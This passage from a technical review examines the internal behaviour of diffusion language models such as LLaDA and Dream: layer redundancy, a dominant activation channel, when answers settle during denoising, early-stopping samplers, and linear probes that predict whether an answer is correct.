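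The table gives each model's accuracy as a share of its accuracy with all layers, averaged over the four benchmarks. Two, four and six layers are 6.3%, 12.5% and 18.8% of LLaDA's 32 layers, and 7.1%, 14.3% and 21.4% of the 28 layers in the other models.

| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Dream, base | 78% | 65% | 17% |
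| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 85% | 43% | 5% |

LLaDA still kept about 74% with eight layers skipped, a quarter of the network. Individual scores are noisy, as the figure above 100% suggests. The MBPP scores also show this, since the base version of Dream kept 48% of its accuracy with two layers skipped even though it kept 91% with three. Noise of that size can't account for the difference between 92% and 5%.

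The similarity curves show the same split between the models. In LLaDA, similarity stays above 0.95 across a plateau from layer 1 to layer 13 and is lowest in layers 24 to 31. Qwen2.5 and Dream have no such plateau. Their similarities dip as early as layers 2 to 6, and their curves stay close to each other through the whole network. Dream's diffusion training evidently preserved most of this structure, so on these measures Dream resembles the AR model it was initialized from more than it resembles LLaDA.

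Goel and colleagues also argue that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of layer skipping, because the base version of Dream lost accuracy more slowly than an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 after the first two layers. The instruction-tuned Dream is a closer match for that model, and it did worse than Qwen2.5 with four layers skipped.

*SimDiff* (2026) removed a quarter of LLaMA2-7B, another AR model, and kept over 91% of its performance, so the table doesn't show that AR models in general can't spare layers. SimDiff chooses layers by combining cosine similarity with a measure of how much each layer transforms its input. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and evaluations differ, but Qwen2.5's collapse may be partly due to the rule used to choose which layers to remove.

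The rule against skipping neighbouring layers matters for LLaDA. With eight layers skipped under this rule, the model kept 94% of its accuracy on GSM8K and 60% on HumanEval. When Goel and colleagues skipped the eight most similar layers regardless of position, it kept only 40% and 8%. Similarity is still a useful guide to which layers to skip. With six layers skipped, the model kept 94% and 83% of its accuracy on the two benchmarks under their method, but 77% and 36% when the layers were chosen at random.

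LLaDA can apparently do without many of its early layers if their neighbours remain, but not without the whole early stretch. Goel and colleagues skipped scattered layers, most of them in the first 40% to 60% of the model, and its performance barely fell. When Zhong and colleagues removed layers 1 to 4, its score fell to 0%. That continuous run included layer 1, which a ranking by similarity would not select for skipping because the layer changes its input so much.

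### One very large activation

In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) compared LLaDA with Llama-3.1-8B, an AR model with a nearly identical architecture. They computed cosine similarity between all pairs of layers on 128 passages of web text, masking a random share of the tokens for LLaDA. LLaDA's early layers were almost identical to one another, even when 15 or more layers apart.

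Much of this similarity comes from a single channel, meaning one coordinate of the hidden state. In roughly the first half of LLaDA's layers, channel 3848 of 4,096 is very large at every position, up to five times as large as the next largest channel. Its size in these layers hardly changes between denoising steps and is about the same whether or not the text contains masks.

It is easy to see how one channel could do this. Suppose it accounts for a share $f$ of the squared length of two hidden states, with the same sign in both, and the remaining coordinates have cosine similarity $\rho$. The overall similarity is then

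$$\mathrm{sim} = f + (1-f)\,\rho$$

With made-up values of 0.9 for $f$ and 0.5 for $\rho$, the two states score 0.95. The other 4,095 coordinates could change a great deal without much effect on the score. When Conzelmann and colleagues set channel 3848 to zero in the calculation, LLaDA's layers looked less alike, but still more alike than Llama's. Leaving out Llama's largest channel made almost no difference.

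They also removed the channel from LLaDA during inference. Accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K fell from 83% to 0%, and the model answered a question about the price of glasses by repeating the word "buy". Removing the largest channel from Llama lowered its accuracy from 83% to 79%.

LLaDA can't work without this channel, even though the channel looks redundant because it barely changes from one layer to the next, which pushes similarity towards 1. Conzelmann and colleagues liken it to a constant bias that the network has learned. LLaDA may collapse without the channel because of normalization, which divides each hidden state by its overall size, so a very large channel shrinks all the others. If the channel held 90% of the squared length, deleting it before normalization would make every other coordinate about three times larger afterwards, and the later computation would receive values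 far outside its usual range. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The channel also complicates another of Goel and colleagues' findings. They compared neighbouring positions within a layer and found similarities above 0.9 throughout the first half of LLaDA, while in Dream and Qwen2.5 the hidden state changed considerably from token to token. They take this as evidence that diffusion training produces "global" representations, which draw on the whole text rather than mostly on the latest tokens. But a channel that is large at every position would also make neighbouring positions look alike, even if the rest of their vectors differed. Repeating the comparison without channel 3848 would show how much of the effect remains.

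Large activations are also common in AR models. *SignRot* (2026) finds that in most of the Llama models it examines, the most extreme ones occur in two to six layers and at no more than about three tokens per sequence. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) describes a second, milder kind in AR models, in which a few channels are large across all tokens. LLaDA's large activations also persist across positions, but LLaDA is unusual in how far one channel dominates and how completely the model fails without it.

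Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already noticed in *Quantization Meets dLLMs* that extreme activations in LLaDA spread over more tokens than in AR models, and that Dream's peaks are smaller. But those activations were inside the feed-forward networks, so they may not be the same phenomenon. In a closer precedent from image recognition, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) reports that long runs of similar layers in large networks reflect one dominant direction that the network passes from layer to layer.

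### Early and late redundancy

In AR models, the layers that change the hidden state least are usually late in the network. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that ShortGPT, a pruning method based on cosine similarity, removes layers 19 to 30 when it has to remove twelve of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers. Another method, Shortened LLaMA, ranks layers by how much worse the model predicts text without them. When each method has to remove six layers, both choose 24 to 29, so in that model the layers that change the hidden state least are largely the ones whose removal harms prediction least.

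LLaDA has the opposite arrangement, and Conzelmann and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They deleted half of each model's weights, taking slightly more from either the early layers (58% in the first, falling to 42% in the last) or the late ones. LLaDA did 8.4% better when the early layers lost more, while Llama did 8.4% worse. Their pruning method protects weights that act on large activations, so channel 3848 should have survived. LLaDA's early layers therefore seem to contain one indispensable channel and a good deal of computation that the model can do without. With 70% of the weights deleted, however, LLaDA answered general-knowledge and common-sense questions better when the late layers had lost more.

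To find out whether diffusion training causes the early redundancy, they trained two 160-million-parameter models, an AR model and a masked DLM, on the same text in the same order.

| Model | Mean similarity among first 4 layers | Mean similarity among last 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| DLM | 0.877 | 0.787 |
| AR model | 0.818 | 0.829 |

The differences are modest but in the same direction as in the large models. The small DLM has no dominant channel, so such a channel can't fully explain why early layers are similar. Conzelmann and colleagues attribute the pattern to the diffusion objective. However, their DLM also had bidirectional attention, which the AR model lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of the objective.

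MDLM is a counterexample. It too learned from scratch with a masked loss, but its redundancy is late. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) compares its 12 layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measure first subtracts the average hidden state from each layer's vectors, then checks whether two layers arrange the same tokens in a similar pattern. Let $a_{ij}$ be the dot product of the vectors for tokens $i$ and $j$ in one layer, after the subtraction, and $b_{ij}$ the same quantity in the other layer. Then

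$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2}}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products. A value near 1 means the patterns match. Average CKA was 0.808 among layers 1 to 5, 0.998 among layers 6 to 12, and only 0.060 between the two groups. Between layers 5 and 6 it dropped to 0.162, and the break fell in the same place at all five noise levels tested.

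The results for MDLM and LLaDA are not strictly comparable, because CKA and cosine similarity can disagree and MDLM also receives the noise level as an input. Still, MDLM shows neither the early redundancy nor the smooth change found in LLaDA. LLaDA is the only large DLM trained from scratch in these comparisons, so the evidence for early redundancy is stronger for LLaDA than for DLMs in general.

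### Smooth change and abrupt readings

LLaDA's lens readings become sensible rather suddenly, near layer 26 of 32, even though adjacent hidden states are similar throughout. The two findings are compatible, because whether the lens returns token $a$ or token $b$ depends only on the sign of

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot \mathcal{N}(h^\ell)$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the unembedding for the two tokens and $\mathcal{N}$ is the final normalization. Cosine similarity covers the whole vector, whereas this sign depends on one direction in it. A small turn can flip the sign if the two scores are close, and a large turn can leave it alone if they are far apart.

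LLaDA's similarities average 0.930 but are lowest in the last layers, around the depth where the readings become sensible. Goel and colleagues found that hidden states stay roughly the same length for the first 60% to 70% of the network and then grow steeply, so the last layers must add much longer vectors than the earlier ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether each layer moves the hidden state towards its final value by measuring the cosine between the layer's update and the whole remaining path to the last layer. The cosine was positive, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the remaining path includes the update itself. If the path consisted of 16 equally long updates, all at right angles to one another, the cosine would still be $1/\sqrt{16}$, or 0.25.

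Their count of predictions that switch between right and wrong from one layer to the next, again judged against LLaDA's own finished text, is a better indication. In the later layers, more predictions switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The rank and probability of the final token also rose with depth, most clearly in the last few layers, so the late improvement involves more than small changes between a few nearly tied tokens.

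The opposite mismatch occurs in MDLM, where layers 6 to 12 are almost indistinguishable by CKA, but halfway through denoising, the lens readings match the finished text far more often at layer 12 than at layer 6. A pruning method that relied on CKA alone would treat those layers as nearly interchangeable, even though the model's predictions improve considerably across them.

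## When answers settle during denoising

At each denoising step, the network outputs a prediction for every masked position. Researchers can therefore track an answer without special tools, reading it long before the sampler reveals it and seeing when it stops changing.

"Settling" can refer to several events, however. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 18, and the network makes these (invented) predictions at the answer's position over eight steps:

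| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 12 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Run B | 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In run A, the prediction first matches the correct answer at step 2 and stops changing at step 4, its commitment time. The sampler might not reveal the token until step 7. Run B predicts the correct answer at one point but then settles on the wrong one. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from measuring different events or leaving out runs like B.

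### Early convergence in LLaDA

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded how far through a run LLaDA's top predictions first matched the correct answer. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and counted only problems where the final text contained the correct answer. In some runs, they also placed the word "Answer:" near the end of the masked text to mark where the answer should go. On GSM8K, they found:

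| Remasking | "Answer:" added | Matched by 25% of steps | Matched by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence | No | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence | Yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | No | 88.5% | 97.2% |

On MMLU, LLaDA already had the correct answer at half the steps for 99% of the problems it eventually got right. The 97.2% figure is also a share of the problems it eventually got right. If LLaDA solved 70% of a benchmark, for example, 97.2% of those would be 68% of all problems.

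The high figures for random remasking also include answers that the sampler has already revealed. Halfway through such a run, about half of all positions are visible, and visible tokens can't change. A correct one-token final answer therefore has about a 50% chance of already being visible. The other 47 or so points of the 97.2% must come from predictions at masked positions, which is still a substantial result.

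The two remasking policies also used different block sizes on GSM8K, with 32 tokens for the low-confidence runs and all 256 for the random runs. With 32-token blocks, an answer near the end has no visible text around it halfway through denoising, which could explain much of the gap between 24.2% and 97.2%.

Li and colleagues also found that predictions for reasoning tokens changed often before the sampler revealed them, while predictions for answer tokens changed much less and settled earlier. In one problem, a robe needs 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. About halfway through the run, the text ended with "The answer is 3", but the calculation 2 / 2 = 1 was still masked.

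### Prophet's stopping rule

Li and colleagues used early convergence to shorten generation. Their method, Prophet, checks at each step how clearly the network favours its top prediction over the runner-up. If $z_{s,i}^{(1)}$ and $z_{s,i}^{(2)}$ are the two highest logits at position $i$ and step $s$, the average gap over the set $R$ of answer positions is

$$\bar{g}_s = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\big(z_{s,i}^{(1)} - z_{s,i}^{(2)}\big)$$

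When this average reaches a threshold, Prophet fills every remaining mask with its top prediction and stops. On GSM8K, the threshold is 8.0 in the first third of the run, 5.0 in the middle third and 3.5 in the last third.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and the run allows 256 steps. At step 64, the gaps are 6.5 and 4.5. Their average, 5.5, is below the threshold of 8.0, so generation continues. If the gaps are the same at step 100, the threshold has dropped to 5.0 and Prophet stops, saving 156 steps. A logit gap of $g$ makes the top token $e^g$ times as probable as the runner-up, so a gap of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable. But the average can be high even when one token is uncertain. Gaps of 9.5 and 1.5 also average 5.5, though the second token is then only 4.5 times as probable as its runner-up.

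On GSM8K, Prophet needed about 160 of 256 steps with LLaDA, and accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run. The largest saving was on Sudoku with Dream, where Prophet used 3.4 times fewer steps and accuracy stayed at 89.0%. Li and colleagues directly measured when answers settle only on LLaDA, so their evidence that Dream's answers settle early comes from these speedups. When LLaDA's final answer to a GSM8K problem was wrong, it had usually last changed in the final fifth of the run. Prophet is therefore less likely to stop early on problems the model gets wrong.

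When Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) later reran Prophet on GSM8K with Dream in *Just on Time*, it used 2.8 times fewer steps, but accuracy fell from 81.1% to 68.6%. Li and colleagues had reported almost no loss of accuracy with a smaller reduction of 1.7 times. Apparently, an answer can settle early in many runs without giving a reliable signal of when to stop.

### Which positions settle first

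Prophet does worst on long texts. *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instruction-tuned Dream's quality score on news summaries fell from 24.4 to 2.8 with Prophet. The paper explains that a small region can become confident while the rest of the text is unresolved.

The paper's own method, SchED, averages the gap over the whole response and lowers the threshold smoothly. In one version, the threshold falls linearly from 7.5 to 2.5. With the instruction-tuned Dream, this cut the number of steps by a factor of 3.8 on average across ten benchmarks, with almost no loss of quality. With the base model, whose predictions stayed uncertain for longer, it saved only 4%.

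Task format mattered too. The same version of SchED used about 16 times fewer steps on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, but only about 1.3 times fewer on GSM8K, which requires a written solution. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the answer options, which let the network become confident early even on difficult questions. (An average over the whole response may also include end-of-text padding, which is easy to predict, so a high average doesn't prove that the answer itself has settled.)

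Kohut and colleagues instead decide separately for each position. Their method, JoT, reveals a token when its probability $p_1$ is large enough relative to the runner-up's probability $p_2$:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} \ge \tau_{\max} - (\tau_{\max} - \tau_{\min})\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more positions near $i$ are visible. The threshold therefore falls from $\tau_{\max}$ towards $\tau_{\min}$ near known text, including the prompt. Kohut and colleagues based this adjustment on Dream's training, which gives more weight to masked tokens with visible neighbours. In their tests the adjustment seemed to help, but they did not directly measure whether masked tokens near visible ones settle first.

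A large ratio between the probabilities of the top two tokens makes later changes unlikely. Suppose the top token is 90 times as probable as the runner-up, and one of the two is correct. The runner-up then has a 1 in 91 chance of being correct. If the model's probabilities are accurate, they should not drift in a predictable direction as more text appears, just as a gambler's money doesn't in a fair game. The runner-up therefore has at most a 2 in 91 chance, or 2.2%, of ever reaching a probability of 1/2 and drawing level. Across 256 positions with this ratio, the runner-up would draw level at no more than 5.6 on average.

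In a test on 500 GSM8K problems with Dream, JoT reached the same final answer as full decoding 87.4% of the time. Accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The bound assumes accurate probabilities, so it can't rule out confident mistakes.

Some kinds of tokens also settle earlier than others. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tracked when tokens committed as LLaDA filled in Wikipedia text. Numbers committed earliest, at step 3.4 on average, followed by nouns at 4.1 and verbs at 4.5. Function words and punctuation came last, at about 4.9 and 5.0. Early answers in arithmetic may partly reflect a general tendency for numbers to settle early, even outside arithmetic.

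Early commitment was also a poor predictor of correctness. In one run, 62.2% of the tokens that committed at the first step were correct, compared with 30.9% of those that committed in the middle and 49.3% of those that committed last.

### Correct answers that disappear

Some runs reach the correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is a Feature*, call this temporal oscillation. They extracted LLaDA's answer from its complete predicted text at every step, then compared how often the final answer was correct with how often the answer was correct at at least one step.

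| Benchmark | Final answer correct, 128 tokens | Correct at any step, 128 tokens | Final answer correct, 512 tokens | Correct at any step, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 47.2% |
| SVAMP | 84.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Countdown | 20.3% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 21.1% |

SVAMP consists of short arithmetic word problems, and Countdown problems require using arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. With 128 tokens, LLaDA had a correct answer during denoising but ended with a wrong one on 12% of all GSM8K problems, more than a third of those it got wrong. With 512 tokens, this gap almost disappeared on GSM8K but barely changed on MATH-500.

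These are predicted answers, which the sampler may not have revealed yet. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the predicted answer was 25, which was correct, at step 55 of 64, and 2 at the end. In a masked model, such an answer can disappear only if at least part of it was still masked. (DiffusionGemma's sampler, by contrast, can also revise tokens it accepted earlier, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).)

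*MDPO* (He, Renz and colleagues, 2025) independently reports the same effect and calls it over-denoising. In its tests, LLaDA generated 512 tokens in 256 steps, without dividing the text into smaller blocks. On MATH-500, 18.2% of final answers were correct, and another 9.8% of problems had a correct answer at an earlier step but not at the end. On Countdown, the figures were 38.7% and 6.2%. Correct answers often appeared very early and then disappeared, and many runs had several short stretches with a correct answer.

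The early successes and later losses on MATH-500 also occurred in a poor setting for that benchmark, because LLaDA was run without blocks. With blocks of 128 tokens, its final accuracy was higher, at 39.4%.

He, Renz and colleagues tested whether bad early tokens were part of the problem by letting the sampler mask visible tokens again at positions where the network had never been very confident. Without smaller blocks, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 45.7% on Countdown but only from 18.2% to 19.2% on MATH-500. Freezing early tokens therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but probably not most of those on MATH-500.

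Counting an answer as correct if it was right at any step also gives the model many chances, since a model that alternates between two candidates will often produce the correct one at some step. Wang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers by voting across steps. Weighting all steps equally lowered accuracy on GSM8K at 128 tokens slightly, from 68.5% to 68.0%. Weighting later steps much more heavily raised it to 70.1%, which recovered only 1.6 of the 12 points. Most of the lost answers were hard to identify without already knowing the solution.

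### How early convergence and oscillation fit together

Wang and colleagues' figures imply that, out of 1,000 GSM8K problems at 128 tokens, LLaDA would finish with the correct answer on 685, reach and lose it on 120, and never reach it on 195. Li and colleagues' convergence figures cover only problems that finish with the correct answer, like the 685. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) makes the same point about Li and colleagues' main analysis. That analysis also tracks only when the correct answer first appears, so a run that finds the answer, loses it and finds it again could still count as early convergence.

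The two sets of results also agree that wrong answers tend to be less stable. Li and colleagues found that wrong answers usually kept changing until late in the run. Wang and colleagues measured instability with temporal semantic entropy, which groups a run's intermediate answers by meaning and computes

$$-\sum_k P_k \log P_k$$

where $P_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th group. If every step counts equally, run A in the opening example scores 0.56 and run B scores 0.66. An answer that never changed would score 0. Questions that LLaDA answered correctly had lower scores on average.

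Training LLaDA to keep this score low, without giving it the correct answers, raised its accuracy on Countdown at 256 tokens from 19.9% to 53.5%. Stability is therefore useful evidence of correctness on some tasks, though a model can also settle on a wrong answer.

### Answers in a fixed position

A settled answer is weaker evidence when the format specifies where the answer goes. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions, with 280 masked positions for reasoning followed by a single masked position for the answer letter. LLaDA's sampler revealed the letter after about 2% of the run, and Dream's after 0.7%, or roughly the second step.

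In ordinary written solutions to MATH-500 problems, those figures were 23% and 42%. The tasks differ as well as the formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed position. When the answer must be one of four letters in a fixed position, the network can become confident in one of them before any reasoning is visible. Low-confidence remasking then reveals that letter early, and it stays fixed. Adding "Answer:" in Li and colleagues' experiment raised the share of matches at half the steps from 24.2% to 75.8%, and it may have worked in a similar way.

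Yeom and colleagues then tested whether revealing the letter so early did harm. They kept its position masked until step 140, about halfway through the run. As a control, they instead delayed a reasoning token that would have appeared at about the same time as the letter.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

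The early letters were often correct, but some wrong ones would have been corrected if the sampler had waited. Each pass sends the whole question through every layer, so the network may do useful computation before any reasoning appears, and the early letters weren't necessarily blind guesses. The results show only that the computation up to that point was less reliable than what came later.

LLaDA sometimes reveals an answer before its reasoning even without a reserved position. On MATH-500 with 512 tokens, it did so in 73.9% of responses, and 77% of the reasoning positions were filled after the answer. With 1,024 tokens, that share fell to 2%. So even in free text, the order depends heavily on how many tokens are available.

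### Hidden states at consecutive steps

Hidden states, like predictions, can be compared across denoising steps. Zhong and colleagues did this for LLaDA on the same ten GSM8K problems they used in their layer tests. The average cosine similarity between final-layer hidden states at consecutive steps stayed between about 0.96 and 0.99 throughout the run.

This is expected, because the sampler changed only two tokens per step. The average also covered the prompt and all finished blocks, whose tokens were the same at both steps, but left out blocks the sampler had not yet reached. Similarity could therefore be lower at the masked positions, where predictions still matter.

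The standard sampler discards these states after every step. Zhong and colleagues built a method called Cross-Step Recurrent Refinement (CSRR) to pass them on instead. It stores the final-layer hidden states $M_s = H_{s-1}^{L}$ from the previous step, where $L$ is the last layer. In the first layer of the next step, after self-attention, each position also attends to the stored states:

$$\tilde{A}_s^1 = A_s^1 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Attn}\big(A_s^1, M_s\big)$$

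Here $A_s^1$ contains the vectors after the ordinary self-attention, $\mathrm{Attn}$ is a new attention module that draws information from $M_s$, and $\alpha$ controls how much of that information is added. The rest of the network then runs as usual. There is nothing to pass on at the first step. The new module increases the number of parameters by 0.82% and the running time by 3.8%.

Zhong and colleagues trained the module on 1,000 reasoning problems so that it could use the stored states. During training, they simulated two consecutive denoising steps, with the first supplying states to the second. In the main version, they also trained small additions to the original network's attention weights. With 256 tokens and 256 steps, the instruction-tuned LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.62% to 83.47%.

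Almost all of that gain could have come from the extra training, though. Training the model on the same data for the same number of steps, but without passing on hidden states, gave 83.24%. The difference of 0.23 percentage points is about three of the 1,319 test problems. Training only the new module gave 80.06%.

The base model provides better evidence for CSRR:

| LLaDA version | Original | Same training, no hidden states passed on | CSRR |
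|---|---|---|---|
| Base, GSM8K | 64.75% | 71.34% | 79.23% |
| Instruction-tuned, GSM8K | 78.62% | 83.24% | 83.47% |
| Base, Countdown | 11.72% | 14.84% | 21.88% |
| Instruction-tuned, Countdown | 21.48% | 25.39% | 29.30% |

On GSM8K, the base model gained almost 8 points over ordinary training on the same data. Both versions also improved on Countdown, so passing on hidden states seems to help in some cases.

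It is less clear that CSRR helps by recovering lost information. At the second step, the stored states depend only on the previous sequence, which is the current one with the latest tokens masked again, so the network could in principle recompute much of what they contain. But CSRR also gives the first layer of the next pass access to the results of all 32 layers. This lets the model build on earlier computation, so the benefit might come from extra effective depth. Training the same module with states from a different problem, or with states computed from the current sequence, would help separate these explanations.

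## What linear probes recover from hidden states

Hidden states can carry information that never appears as a predicted token, such as whether the finished answer will be correct or how much of the text is still masked. Researchers look for this information by training linear probes on the hidden states while keeping the language model fixed.

### Training and testing a probe

For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe computes

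$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer and step, then test each one on examples it has not seen.

The usual metric is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy can mislead. If a model gets 78% of questions right, a probe that always answers "correct" is 78% accurate, but its AUC is only 0.5.

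Probes that predict whether an answer is correct need two controls. The first is for chance. With hundreds of combinations of layer and step, some probe will score above 0.5 by luck, so researchers also train probes on randomly shuffled labels to see how high a score luck alone can produce. The second is for question difficulty, because a probe can score well just by recognizing hard questions, without detecting anything about a particular answer.

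Difficulty is easy to read in AR models. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used hidden states from the end of the question to predict whether AR models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), even prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether an AR model's program would pass its tests.

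### Predicting whether LLaDA and Dream will be correct

*Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026) trained probes on LLaDA and Dream for four tasks: producing JSON that matches a reference, solving GSM8K problems, writing MBPP programs, and answering multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge.

The probes use hidden states saved at steps 0, 1, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 127 of each 128-step denoising run. The answer was divided into four equal regions, and the hidden states within each region were averaged, then compressed to 64 numbers before the probe was trained. LLaDA has 33 sets of hidden states, so this gives 132 probes per step. The table shows the best probe's AUC as a range across the two models. The last column is for a probe trained to predict whether a DLM's output would be correct from the hidden state of the AR model Qwen2.5-7B at the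 final prompt token.

| Task | DLM, step 0 | DLM, best step | Qwen2.5, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.78–0.80 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.69 |
| MBPP | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.76 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.67 |

With shuffled labels, the best probes reached only 0.53 to 0.58, so chance does not explain these scores. Chiu and Liu describe the JSON curve as flat because it starts high and gains only about 0.04, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 on the other tasks. They conclude that the prompt largely determines whether the structure will be right, whereas signs of correct reasoning build up during denoising. The contrast is less clear for LLaDA alone, whose best score exceeds its step 0 score by 0.07 on JSON and 0.08 on GSM8K.

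At step 0, every answer position is masked, so the hidden states depend only on the prompt and the number of masks. A probe at that step can learn which prompts the model tends to get right, but it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one on the same prompt. Probes on Qwen2.5's hidden states, which contain nothing about the DLM's run, predicted the outcome about as well as probes on the DLM's own states on every task except JSON. Most of the signal at step 0 therefore seems to be prompt difficulty.

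Chiu and Liu also tried to use the early signal to pick better runs. For each JSON prompt, they started five runs with different random seeds, scored them at step 1, and finished only the highest-scoring one. This did not improve either model's accuracy. The result fits the difficulty explanation, but the test was hard to pass because the sampler had revealed only about two tokens by then and the five runs were still nearly identical.

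### What denoising adds

The later gains do not require anything specific to diffusion. Only tokens pass from one step to the next, so the hidden states at step 127 are the same as those from a single pass over the nearly finished text. Any signal that accumulates across steps must therefore accumulate in the visible tokens. A wrong calculation is presumably easier to detect once it has been written out.

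Chiu and Liu call this gain unique to DLMs, but they probed the AR model no further than the end of the prompt. A probe placed partway through an AR model's answer might improve too. They acknowledge that any repeated refinement could produce the gain, and that they did not test AR methods that make several passes.

Looped language models are a useful comparison because they run the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that their hidden states predict correctness before any answer appears. A baseline using features of the question did about as well across questions, but the hidden states still carried some information about correctness when two answers to the same question were compared. Diffusion models are therefore not the only models whose hidden states carry information about correctness beyond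 the difficulty of the question.

Output length is another possible explanation for Chiu and Liu's scores, but it accounts for only part of the JSON result and little of the rest. On JSON, probes distinguished long outputs from short ones with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, so a correctness probe could rely on length if correct and wrong outputs tend to differ in length. When Chiu and Liu matched the lengths of correct and wrong outputs, Dream's AUC on JSON fell from 0.84 to 0.75 and LLaDA's from 0.85 to 0.81. The drops were 0.02 and 0.04 on GSM8K, and there were none on MBPP or ARC-Challenge.

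The best layers also differed between the models. In LLaDA they were mostly layers 22 to 28, except on MBPP, where they ranged from 15 to 31. In Dream they stayed between layers 15 and 25 on three tasks, but on JSON they were layers 17 to 23 in the early steps and layers 4 to 7 from step 32 onwards. Chiu and Liu suggest that diffusion training let Dream use lower layers for simple tasks while keeping the hierarchy it inherited from Qwen2.5 for harder ones.

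There may also be a simpler explanation. By step 32 some of the JSON is visible, and early layers may be a good place to read simple properties such as its length, which mattered most for this model and task. The choice of layer was also fairly noisy. There were only 272 JSON examples, and when Chiu and Liu chose the best layer on separate data, Dream's JSON scores fell by 0.035 on average, the largest drop of any setting.

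### Comparing answers to the same problem

A more direct way to remove difficulty is to compare only attempts at the same problem. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, did this for six diffusion models that write code. Their probe is the difference between two averages,

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{pass}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{fail})$$

and an attempt's score is how far its hidden state points along $v$. They calculated the AUC within each problem and then averaged over problems. The best layer's AUC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the six models, so hidden states do carry information about a particular attempt.

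To check that the probe was not just detecting a style of code, the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=, that altered whether they passed. For DiffuCoder-7B, the probe still separated passing from failing versions, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks.

The probe may not add anything to the model's own confidence. On DiffuCoder, the probe reached 0.842, while a confidence score based on the entropy of the model's predictions reached 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an AR model, the probe did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.677 against 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, too few to establish that the two are equal.

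Chiu and Liu, by contrast, found that their probes beat confidence measures in all eight combinations of model and task, by about 0.10 on average. Two differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Chiu and Liu compared different problems, so their probes could benefit from information about difficulty. They also measured confidence only at masked positions, which become scarce late in the run, whereas Miglani and colleagues could measure it over the finished program.

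*LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) controlled for confidence by pairing correct math answers with wrong ones that were similar on 18 visible statistics, including confidence, entropy and stability. The answers came from DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.0, and all had stopped changing by the midpoint of denoising. After this matching, classifiers using the visible statistics reached AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.65, while classifiers using hidden states from one chosen step and layer reached 0.75 to 0.83. A recurrent network that followed the hidden states over several steps raised the AUC by another 0.01 to 0.04.

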